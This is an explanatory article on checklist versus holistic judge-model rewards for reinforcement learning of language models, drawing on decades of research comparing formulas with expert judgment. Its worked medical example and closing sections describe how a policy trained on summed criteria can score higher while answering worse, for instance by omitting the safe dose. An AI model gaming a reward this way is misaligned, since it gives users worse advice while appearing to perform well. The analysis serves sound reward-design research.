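# Criterion checklists and holistic model judgment as reward signals

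## What checklist rewards and holistic rewards are

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often produce the reward by comparing a result with the known one or running tests. Medical advice, essays and explanations cannot be checked this way, so a person or another model has to judge them. A holistic reward is a single overall judgment of the answer. A checklist reward combines separate verdicts on each of a list of stated requirements, using a fixed formula.

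Checklist and holistic rewards can use the same judge and even the same requirements. The difference is then that a formula weighs the requirements in a checklist reward, while the judge weighs them in a holistic one. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas at this kind of weighing since the 1950s, and the formulas have often done better.

### How a score changes the policy

One widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of answers (64 in that paper). A scorer gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the method turns the reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

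$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from a reference model. An answer is therefore rewarded only for scoring higher than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score in the group, or doubling them all, doesn't change the advantages. When all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no signal. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard.

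Preference tuning works from pairs instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known version in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), where the training data consist of two answers to a prompt and a label for the better one. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. A checklist can supply the labels: *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to score both answers on the same criteria and prefer the higher total. This discards the size of the gap and the criteria that produced it. Shan and Shao (2026) list examples of both approaches in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. One method feeds checklist scores to GRPO, and another, RLCF, feeds a weighted checklist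 sum to DPO.

### Reward models, judge models and rubrics

The older kind of holistic reward comes from a trained reward model. People compare pairs of answers and record which one they prefer, but not why. A network then learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit surface features, such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons.

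A judge model is a language model instructed to score answers, often an off-the-shelf model with no special training for the job. Its instruction may contain only the prompt and the answer, or also a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". It borrows a scale from educational testing for how finely a rubric divides quality. At the coarse end, a grader gives one overall judgment; in the middle, a separate mark for each of several dimensions; and at the fine end, a yes or no to each of many small propositions. Checklist rewards mostly sit at the fine end. Educators also speak of "holistic rubrics", but for rewards, a score given without any list of criteria counts as rubric-free judgment.

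*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, gives several reasons to score criteria separately. Doing so makes a halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion influences the verdict on another, less likely. Developers can also measure agreement on each criterion and find the unreliable ones. Finally, a system that receives the separate verdicts can work on the requirements it fails. This last advantage shrinks once a formula adds the verdicts together, because GRPO then receives one number per answer, as it would from a holistic judge.

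Criteria can come from experts or another model. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide, and label every item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

### Two ways to combine the criteria

In explicit aggregation the judge checks each criterion on its own and a formula does the rest. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that criterion. With $k$ criteria, the reward in Gunjal and colleagues' version is

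$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The division puts prompts with long and short lists on one scale. It makes little difference under GRPO, which compares answers only within a prompt. A sum or average of this kind is the default in the field, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), though some methods replace the yes or no with the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. Lists may also contain penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives penalties negative weights, leaves them out of the denominator and clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

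In implicit aggregation the judge receives the whole list and returns one score:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y}) = f_\phi\big(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the judge model and the $d_j$ are the criteria, with their importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues instructed the judge to "consider all rubrics holistically" and give a rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights this way, but the judge's implicit weights can't be inspected. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) models such a verdict as a sum with hidden weights that add up to 1, so a difference in originality, for example, changes the verdict only in proportion to originality's small weight. An explicit sum dilutes each criterion in the same way, but its weights are visible.

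The hidden-weights model may also understate what the judge can do. A judge that considers everything together can let the value of one criterion depend on another, which a weighted sum can't express. But it can also weigh the same facts differently from one answer to the next.

Rubric-free judgment is the third reward signal to compare. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on all three. "Likert" refers to a numbered rating scale.

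| Arm | What the judge receives | What the judge returns | What combines the criteria | Name in *Rubrics as Rewards* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rubric-free judgment | Prompt and answer | One score, 1–10 | The judge, with no list | Direct-Likert |
| (b) Implicit aggregation | Prompt, answer and criteria | One score, 1–10 | The judge | RaR-Implicit |
| (c) Explicit aggregation | Prompt, answer and criteria | A yes or no for each criterion | A weighted sum | RaR-Explicit |

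Comparing rubric-free judgment with implicit aggregation tests the effect of the criteria, because the judge does the combining in both. Comparing implicit with explicit aggregation keeps the criteria the same and tests the effect of how they are combined, which is the question the psychologists studied. Many papers compare a checklist sum directly with a rubric-free score. This changes both the criteria and the method of combining, so if the checklist does better, the criteria alone might explain it. If the checklist is compared with a trained reward model, the scorer changes as well.

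Even comparing implicit with explicit aggregation doesn't fully isolate the effect of aggregation, because a judge that must answer yes or no on every item may read more carefully than one that gives only an overall score. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, comes close to separating the effect of aggregation from that of careful reading. Its judge sees the full list in one pass, like the judge in the older benchmark WildBench, but returns a verdict on each item instead of a single score from 1 to 10. A stricter test would collect the verdicts once and have both the judge and the formula combine them.

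### A worked example

A medical case in the appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* illustrates the arithmetic. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is dangerously acidic), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. That dose would correct the full deficit, but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

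The rubric has six positive criteria, whose weights sum to 22, and a pitfall item with a weight of −1, which is left out of the calculation here. Suppose the policy writes two answers. The long one meets every criterion except the safe dose. The short one applies the formula, gives the safe dose, explains why the first correction should be partial, and does nothing else.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, no safe dose | Terse answer |
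|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | failed | met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | met | met |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | met | failed |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | met | failed |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | failed |
| Score with these weights | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 14/22 = 0.64 |
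| Score with equal weights | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The long answer wins, although it never gives the number that the question asked for. Three lesser items, worth 8 points together, more than compensate for the missing 5. Equal weights widen the lead from 0.14 to 0.33. The weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training (1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional) give the long answer 0.77 and the terse one 0.61. With the other weights fixed, the safe dose would need a weight above 8 for the terse answer to win. In a GRPO group of these two answers, the long one would get a positive advantage and the terse one a negative advantage of the same size.

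This happens even when the rubric rates each item's importance correctly. The instructions for writing the rubrics define an Essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but when points are summed, missing one only lowers the total by 5.

The calculation step also illustrates configural information. Calculating 780 mEq is useful if the answer then recommends 150, but on its own it may leave a reader with a dose more than five times too large. The sum includes the same 3 points either way. If the long answer also lost its explanation of partial correction, nothing in it would point away from 780, yet it would still score 13/22, or 0.59, just below the terse answer. A clinician reading the whole answer would presumably mark it far lower, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a judge model would too.

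Weights also affect how finely a reward distinguishes between answers. The six weighted criteria allow 21 different scores, while six equally weighted criteria allow seven and a rating from 1 to 10 allows ten. Under equal weights, an answer that lacks only the safe dose ties with one that lacks only the optional remark on the base deficit, so GRPO can't reinforce one more than the other.

### HealthBench

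Several experiments on checklist rewards measure their results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, and language models generated most of the conversations. The benchmark covers seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, and five axes of quality, including accuracy and completeness. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations.

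Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In two criteria quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria used in the paper described content to avoid.

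A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the original protocol, decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. A conversation's score is the total points for the criteria met, including penalties, divided by the maximum possible positive points. If the positive criteria offer 20 points and an answer earns 12 of them but triggers an 8-point penalty, it scores 4/20, or 0.2. A single conversation can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the overall result as the mean over conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1. Each conversation therefore has equal weight, regardless of how many criteria it has.

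The grader is fairly reliable on single criteria. Agnoli and colleagues repeated a check from the original study on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1). This does not establish whether the total score ranks whole answers as a physician would. Zheng and colleagues note that the total is compensatory, meaning that strength on some criteria can offset failure on others, with no minimum that an answer has to reach.

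HealthBench's score is an explicit aggregation, so a policy trained to collect points from one checklist is then tested on another. This may favour checklist training over holistic training for reasons unrelated to better advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore uses two scores, one based on criteria specific to each conversation and the other on separate consensus criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. Scores also depend on the grader. Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to give rewards in training and to grade the finished policies, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained with one judge and graded with another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HealthBench percentages therefore can't be compared across papers, and only differences within a paper help show which reward worked better.

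## Studies of human prediction: formulas against experts

HealthBench's scoring method has a forerunner in 1920s Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the state parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess picked 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, then scored each as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

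Burgess also compared his sums with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using data on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85% of the time for the first psychiatrist, 80% for the second, and 86% for a cut-off at ten favourable factors. For predictions of a violation, the figures were 30%, 51% and 51%. The cut-off did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

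### Meehl's distinction

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered this and similar comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the kind of information people collect from the way they combine it. An interviewer's impression of a patient can be recorded as a rating and entered into a formula, while a clinician can weigh test scores by intuition. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls combination "clinical" when it relies on informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and "mechanical" when it follows a fixed procedure such as an equation.

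Meehl asked only about how information is combined, so a fair test gives the formula and the clinicians the same information. He found about 20 comparisons. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, even though the clinicians often had extra information. In a checklist reward, the judge model's verdicts on the criteria are the information, and the weighted sum combines them mechanically.

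### Dawes's five comparisons

According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Meehl had shown that "proper" linear models beat intuition. A linear model is a weighted sum of cues, and it is proper if someone has chosen the weights to fit known outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes asked whether "improper" models, with weights that nobody has optimized, would win too. The weights could be equal, copied from an expert's habits or even random. He drew on five studies that he and Bernard Corrigan had summarized in 1974:

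- **Diagnosis.** 29 clinical psychologists judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The outcome was a later diagnosis based on fuller information.
- **Grades, Illinois judges.** 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other psychology students at the University of Illinois from 10 cues, including test scores, college grades and ratings by peers.
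- **Grades, Oregon judges.** 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon made the same predictions about the same 90 students.
- **Faculty ratings.** An Oregon admissions committee had rated its applicants. Faculty members later rated 111 of the admitted students on a five-point scale, from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The formulas used three cues: an entrance exam score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college.
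- **Ellipses.** Participants estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness, and learned the true value after each attempt. The experimenters had calculated the values with a formula.

The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The regression column shows the correlation for fitted weights on cases not used to fit them. The last column gives the highest correlation that any set of weights could achieve on those same cases.

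| Study | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
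| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. They also beat regression on new cases in every study except the diagnosis one, where 861 patients were plenty for fitting 11 weights. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan put the cues on a common scale, decided whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and then drew only the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 sets for each study. On average, these weights did as well as the judges or better.

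The five rows contain less evidence than they appear to. The two grade studies cover the same 90 students, so their last four columns are identical. The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The results for individual judges are more persuasive. Only 5 of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights at diagnosis, and none of the 80 Illinois judges did better at predicting grades.

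The ellipses are an example of configural information, because the effect of each cue depended on the other two. The true value was $ij + jk + ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three cues, but a plain sum of the cues still correlated 0.97 with it. Dawes notes that a linear model can work even when the true relationship isn't linear, as long as the model approximates it. A high correlation across many ellipses can still hide large errors on a few unusual ones.

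### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

The "model of the judge" column comes from a procedure that psychologists call bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method of that name). A researcher records an expert's predictions for many cases, uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce them, and then replaces the expert with the weighted sum. The model is fitted only to the expert's judgments, not to the outcomes, yet it usually predicts the outcomes better than the expert does. This was true for 26 of the 29 clinicians in the diagnosis study and for every judge in the Illinois study.

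Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. When Lewis Goldberg reanalysed the data, correcting for the lopsided distributions of the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

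The usual explanation is that experts apply their own policy inconsistently. Someone who normally gives grades twice the weight of test scores may reverse this for an applicant who reminds them of a former student. A regression averages such departures away. The "lens model" of judgment expresses this in an equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used to analyse five decades of studies:

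$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome. $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the judgments, and is used to measure the judge's consistency. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums and measures how good the judge's weights are. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum misses, such as a pattern among the cues or a fact the researchers never recorded.

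Replacing the judge with the model sets $R_s$ to 1 and removes the second term, leaving an accuracy of $G R_e$. The model is therefore more accurate whenever the judge's inconsistency lowers accuracy by more than the judge's extra knowledge raises it. Across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008)), the averages were $G = 0.81$, $R_e = 0.79$, $R_s = 0.80$ and $C = 0.05$. Mean accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. At these average values, inconsistency lowers the correlation by about 0.13 and the extra knowledge raises it by about 0.02. $C$ would have to be about 0.35, seven times its average, for the judge to match the model.

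Two of Karelaia and Hogarth's comparisons matter for rubrics. With two or three cues, the judges' weights matched the right ones well ($G = 0.88$), but with more than three, $G$ fell to 0.71, and rubrics often have ten criteria or more. However, $C$ averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, against 0.03 when the researchers supplied them. Judges who look at the raw material apparently pick up some things the researchers' list of cues leaves out.

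Most of the benefit of bootstrapping may come from consistency. Dawes reasoned that if a model of an expert works because it preserves the expert's sense of what matters most, then the expert's weights should predict better than random ones. In his table, they predict better in two rows and worse in three.

### What the experts are needed for

Random weights worked only because someone had already chosen relevant cues and worked out whether a higher value on each predicted a better or worse outcome. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that "the whole trick" is to know which variables to look at and then how to add. Dawes thought people were good at choosing the variables and bad at adding them up. His sums also depend on what he calls conditional monotonicity, meaning that more of a cue must go with a better outcome, whatever the values of the other cues.

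Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease shows how experts can supply the observations and a formula can combine them. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died, coding a set of features in each biopsy and then rating the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict it. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because its weights were fitted to survival data, while the doctors were rating severity, which isn't quite the same as predicting survival.

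Dawes's best-known example predicts how happy a couple is by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Among 27 people who kept records in Oregon, this difference correlated 0.40 with their happiness ratings, though neither cue alone was a statistically significant predictor. A Texas study of 28 couples found a higher correlation of 0.81, possibly because the couples rated their happiness after seeing their own records. The formula uses almost no expertise beyond the choice of the two cues and the decision to subtract one from the other.

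Dawes also recommended sums where nobody can measure the outcome, as is usual when a rubric is used to score an essay or medical advice. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition, and the two sides argued for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they named three dimensions: stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones, and the city council accepted the winning bullet. It stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them. The case suggests that the procedure can settle a dispute, but no outcome data could show that equal weights had picked the best bullet. Dawes adds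 that for all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, so any weighting would have chosen one of the eight.

### The meta-analyses

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) collected 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Recht's summary, formulas won in 46% of the comparisons, experts won in fewer than 6%, and 48% were close. Recht also reports a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

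*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is a smaller meta-analysis of hiring and university admissions, covering 25 samples from 17 studies. The formulas used only information that the experts also had. A formula's weights fit the data used to set them better than they fit new cases, so the table gives both the raw correlation and the correlation after the strictest correction for this.

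| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, expected on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Career advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Before correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though in two of them by no more than 0.02. After the strict correction, the formula clearly leads for three of the outcomes and ties for the other two. Kuncel and colleagues' headline claim, an improvement of more than 50% for job performance, is based on a milder correction that puts the formula's correlation at 0.44.

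In eight of the samples, the formula added or averaged the ratings with equal weights, which makes these samples the closest to a checklist. Such a formula has no fitted weights to correct. It beat the experts in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17.

### Random weights and hiring experts

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated Dawes and Corrigan's random-weights test on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including communication, leadership and motivation, and then combined these ratings into an overall one. Because the same experts gave the dimension ratings, the study compares two ways of combining the same set of ratings, which few experiments with judge models do. The outcome measure was the supervisor's later rating of the candidate's work.

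The simulation had two versions. In one, the computer drew seven positive weights at random and applied them to every candidate. In the other, it drew seven new weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge with no stable policy. Yu and Kuncel ran each version 10,000 times. The table gives the average correlations with job performance.

| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, sample 1 (195) | Company B, sample 2 (421) |
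|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Weights fitted to these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

When each random set of weights was kept the same for all candidates, all 10,000 sets beat the experts at Company B and 77% did at Company A. The experts did better than most of the simulated judges who changed their weights for each candidate, so they weren't just guessing, but at Company B their correlations were close to the average for those judges. Keeping the weights the same for every candidate roughly doubled the accuracy of random weights in all three samples. Moving from equal to fitted weights produced a smaller gain, which the table overstates because the fitted weights were tested on the same candidates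 used to fit them.

Equal weights helped much less at Company A, where the gap was 0.02. Yu and Kuncel couldn't explain the difference between the companies, and they had too few cases per expert to tell whether some experts were consistently good.

### Objections and replies

Experts predicted about as well as formulas in nearly half of the comparisons in the largest meta-analysis. A hospital or an employer still has a reason to use the formula when the two tie, since adding numbers costs less than convening a panel. This argument is weaker for judge models, because separate verdicts on a dozen criteria usually take more computation than one overall score.

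The margins also look small. One dean told Dawes that the formula for graduate admissions correlated only 0.4 with later faculty ratings and the committee's judgments 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula explained 16% of the variance and the committee 4%, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. Other critics objected to using correlations as a measure, because some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions are about choosing the best of several candidates, so the ranking is what matters, and a correlation reflects that well. His reply is a good one for admissions but less convincing for medical advice, where one dangerous answer may matter more than the ranking of all the harmless ones.

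In many of these studies the experts had more information than the formula, although clinicians have complained that the studies deny them the information they normally use. Kuncel and colleagues report that experts had this advantage in many of the hiring studies, and Yu and Kuncel think their experts may also have seen résumés and individual test results. The one sample in which the experts beat the formula gives the complaint some support. Faculty ratings of 38 graduate students correlated 0.74 with later success, against 0.54 for the formula, and the faculty had seen an achievement record that the formula left out. Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice a rare decisive fact, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home, but he insisted that someone should count how often clinicians are right when they make such exceptions.

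The outcomes in these studies tend to be easy to record, such as grades, diagnoses and parole violations. Dawes conceded that they were "short-term and unprofound", but he saw no reason why experts would do relatively better on deeper or more distant outcomes, and pointed out that critics had had 25 years to produce an example. This shifts the burden of proof without providing evidence about those outcomes. However, some of the recorded outcomes, such as faculty and supervisors' ratings, are themselves overall human judgments, and simple sums predicted them better than earlier overall judgments did. This is encouraging for checklist rewards, because a reward should often measure a person's overall opinion of the answer.

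### Conditions the studies share

All these studies score predictions against an outcome that the researchers could express as a number or a category, and they average the scores over many cases. Recht argues that this almost guarantees a win for statistics. Take all the cases with the same recorded data $x$, and let $q_x$ be the fraction in which the outcome occurred. If $S(p,y)$ is the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$ (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), the average penalty for these cases is

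$$q_x\,S(p,1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p,0)$$

The best prediction depends only on the rate $q_x$ and the choice of penalty. With squared error, it is $q_x$ itself. No judge who relies on the same data can do better on average than a rule that always gives this prediction. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. The argument concerns an ideal rule that knows the true rates, so it doesn't explain why crude sums with equal or random weights beat experts, and the evidence for that result still comes from experiments.

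The formula also received cues that were already coded. Exam scores are numbers, and experts had first turned biopsies and interviews into ratings. A judge model has to do this coding itself, for example by deciding whether a paragraph of medical advice "explains why the first correction is partial". Any errors in these verdicts carry over into the total score.

Finally, the people in these studies weren't trying to score well on the formula. Yu and Kuncel calculated their sums decades after most of the assessments, and the Oregon students took their exams before Dawes calculated his. People who know how a selection system works can change their behaviour. Kuncel and colleagues cite evidence that law school applicants who knew their chances of admission mostly avoided schools for which they were under- or overqualified, so the schools ended up with very different pools of applicants. A policy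 in reinforcement learning is a more extreme case, because every training step makes the answers that scored well on the formula more likely.

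## The mathematics of equal weights

Equal weights, and even random ones, predicted grades and job performance well largely for mathematical reasons. Two weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in nearly the same order if both give every cue the right sign. Weights fitted to a small sample also contain errors that equal weights avoid. Both effects depend on conditions that exam scores and personality ratings often meet but a rubric may not.

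### Two cues

Suppose the true value of a case is a weighted sum of cues with weights $w_i$, and someone uses the weights $v_i$ instead. The cues are standardized, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between cues $i$ and $j$ (with $\rho_{ii}=1$), the two sums correlate at

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i v_j \rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \rho_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} v_i v_j \rho_{ij}}}$$

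Take two cues with true weights of 3 and 1, and a formula that weights them equally. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the cues, this becomes

$$c = \frac{4(1+\rho)}{\sqrt{(10+6\rho)(2+2\rho)}}$$

The result is 0.96 if the cues correlate at 0.5, 0.89 if they are uncorrelated, and 0.76 if they correlate at −0.5. So a threefold error in the relative weights has little effect unless the cues are negatively correlated.

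This is because the true value, $3z_1 + z_2$, equals $2(z_1+z_2) + (z_1-z_2)$. Equal weights capture the sum of the cues and miss only the difference between them. That difference accounts for 8% of the variance in true value when the correlation between the cues is 0.5, 20% when it is zero and 43% when it is −0.5. When two cues rise and fall together, their difference hardly varies, so a formula loses little by ignoring it.

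Larger errors in the weights do more damage, but less than one might expect. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, calculates that when two uncorrelated cues have true weights of 5 and 1, an equally weighted score correlates 0.83 with the correctly weighted one. Dawes points out that even reversing the weights, using 1 and 2 where 2 and 1 are right, gives 0.80. If two cues don't correlate negatively, the correlation for equal weights is at least 0.71, a minimum reached when one of the cues is worthless.

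These figures compare one formula with another. The cruder formula's accuracy equals $c$ times the correlation between the best weighted sum and the outcome. This is because whatever the best sum leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every cue, so no other weighting of the cues can explain it. In the Illinois grades data, where equal weights reached 0.60 and the best weights 0.69, the two sums must have correlated at about 0.87.

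### Many cues

Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated cues, almost any set of positive weights gives the same ranking. The effect is easy to see when every pair of cues has the same correlation $\rho$. For $k$ cues, the squared correlation between the equally weighted sum and the true one is then

$$c^2 = \frac{(1-\rho) + k\rho}{(1-\rho)(1+s) + k\rho}$$

where $s$ measures how uneven the true weights are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The term $k\rho$ appears above and below the line and grows with every added cue, while the unevenness $s$ need not grow. The table gives $c$ when half the true weights are 3 and half are 1, so that $s = 0.25$.

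| Correlation between cues | 2 cues | 10 cues | 20 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The bottom row shows that equal weights can work poorly for long rubrics. A correlation of −0.05 between two criteria would be too small to notice in most data, but when every pair among 20 criteria has that correlation, equal weights are a poor substitute for the true ones.

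Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out the worst case in 1975. In McClelland's statement of their result, the lowest possible squared correlation between equal weights and the true ones is

$$c^2_{\min} = \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

The correlation between equally weighted and optimally weighted scores is lowest when one cue deserves all the weight. In that case, it is still 0.74 for ten cues that correlate with each other at 0.5, but only 0.32 for ten uncorrelated cues. This minimum falls as the list gets longer. In Wilks's result, longer lists raise the correlation because Wilks assumes that no single cue dominates. A medical rubric in which one item decides whether the patient is safe is close to Einhorn and Hogarth's worst case.

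Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated the average loss instead. He took $k$ uncorrelated cues whose true regression weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. According to his "equal weights theorem", the expected loss is less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance. The correct value is twice that, $k/48$, because a weight spread evenly over an interval of length 0.5 has an average squared error of $0.5^2/12 = 1/48$. For two cues, the expected loss is therefore 4.2% of the variance instead of 2.1%. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, report that Laughlin had already found errors in Wainer's estimate of the loss, but they considered his conclusions tenable and important.

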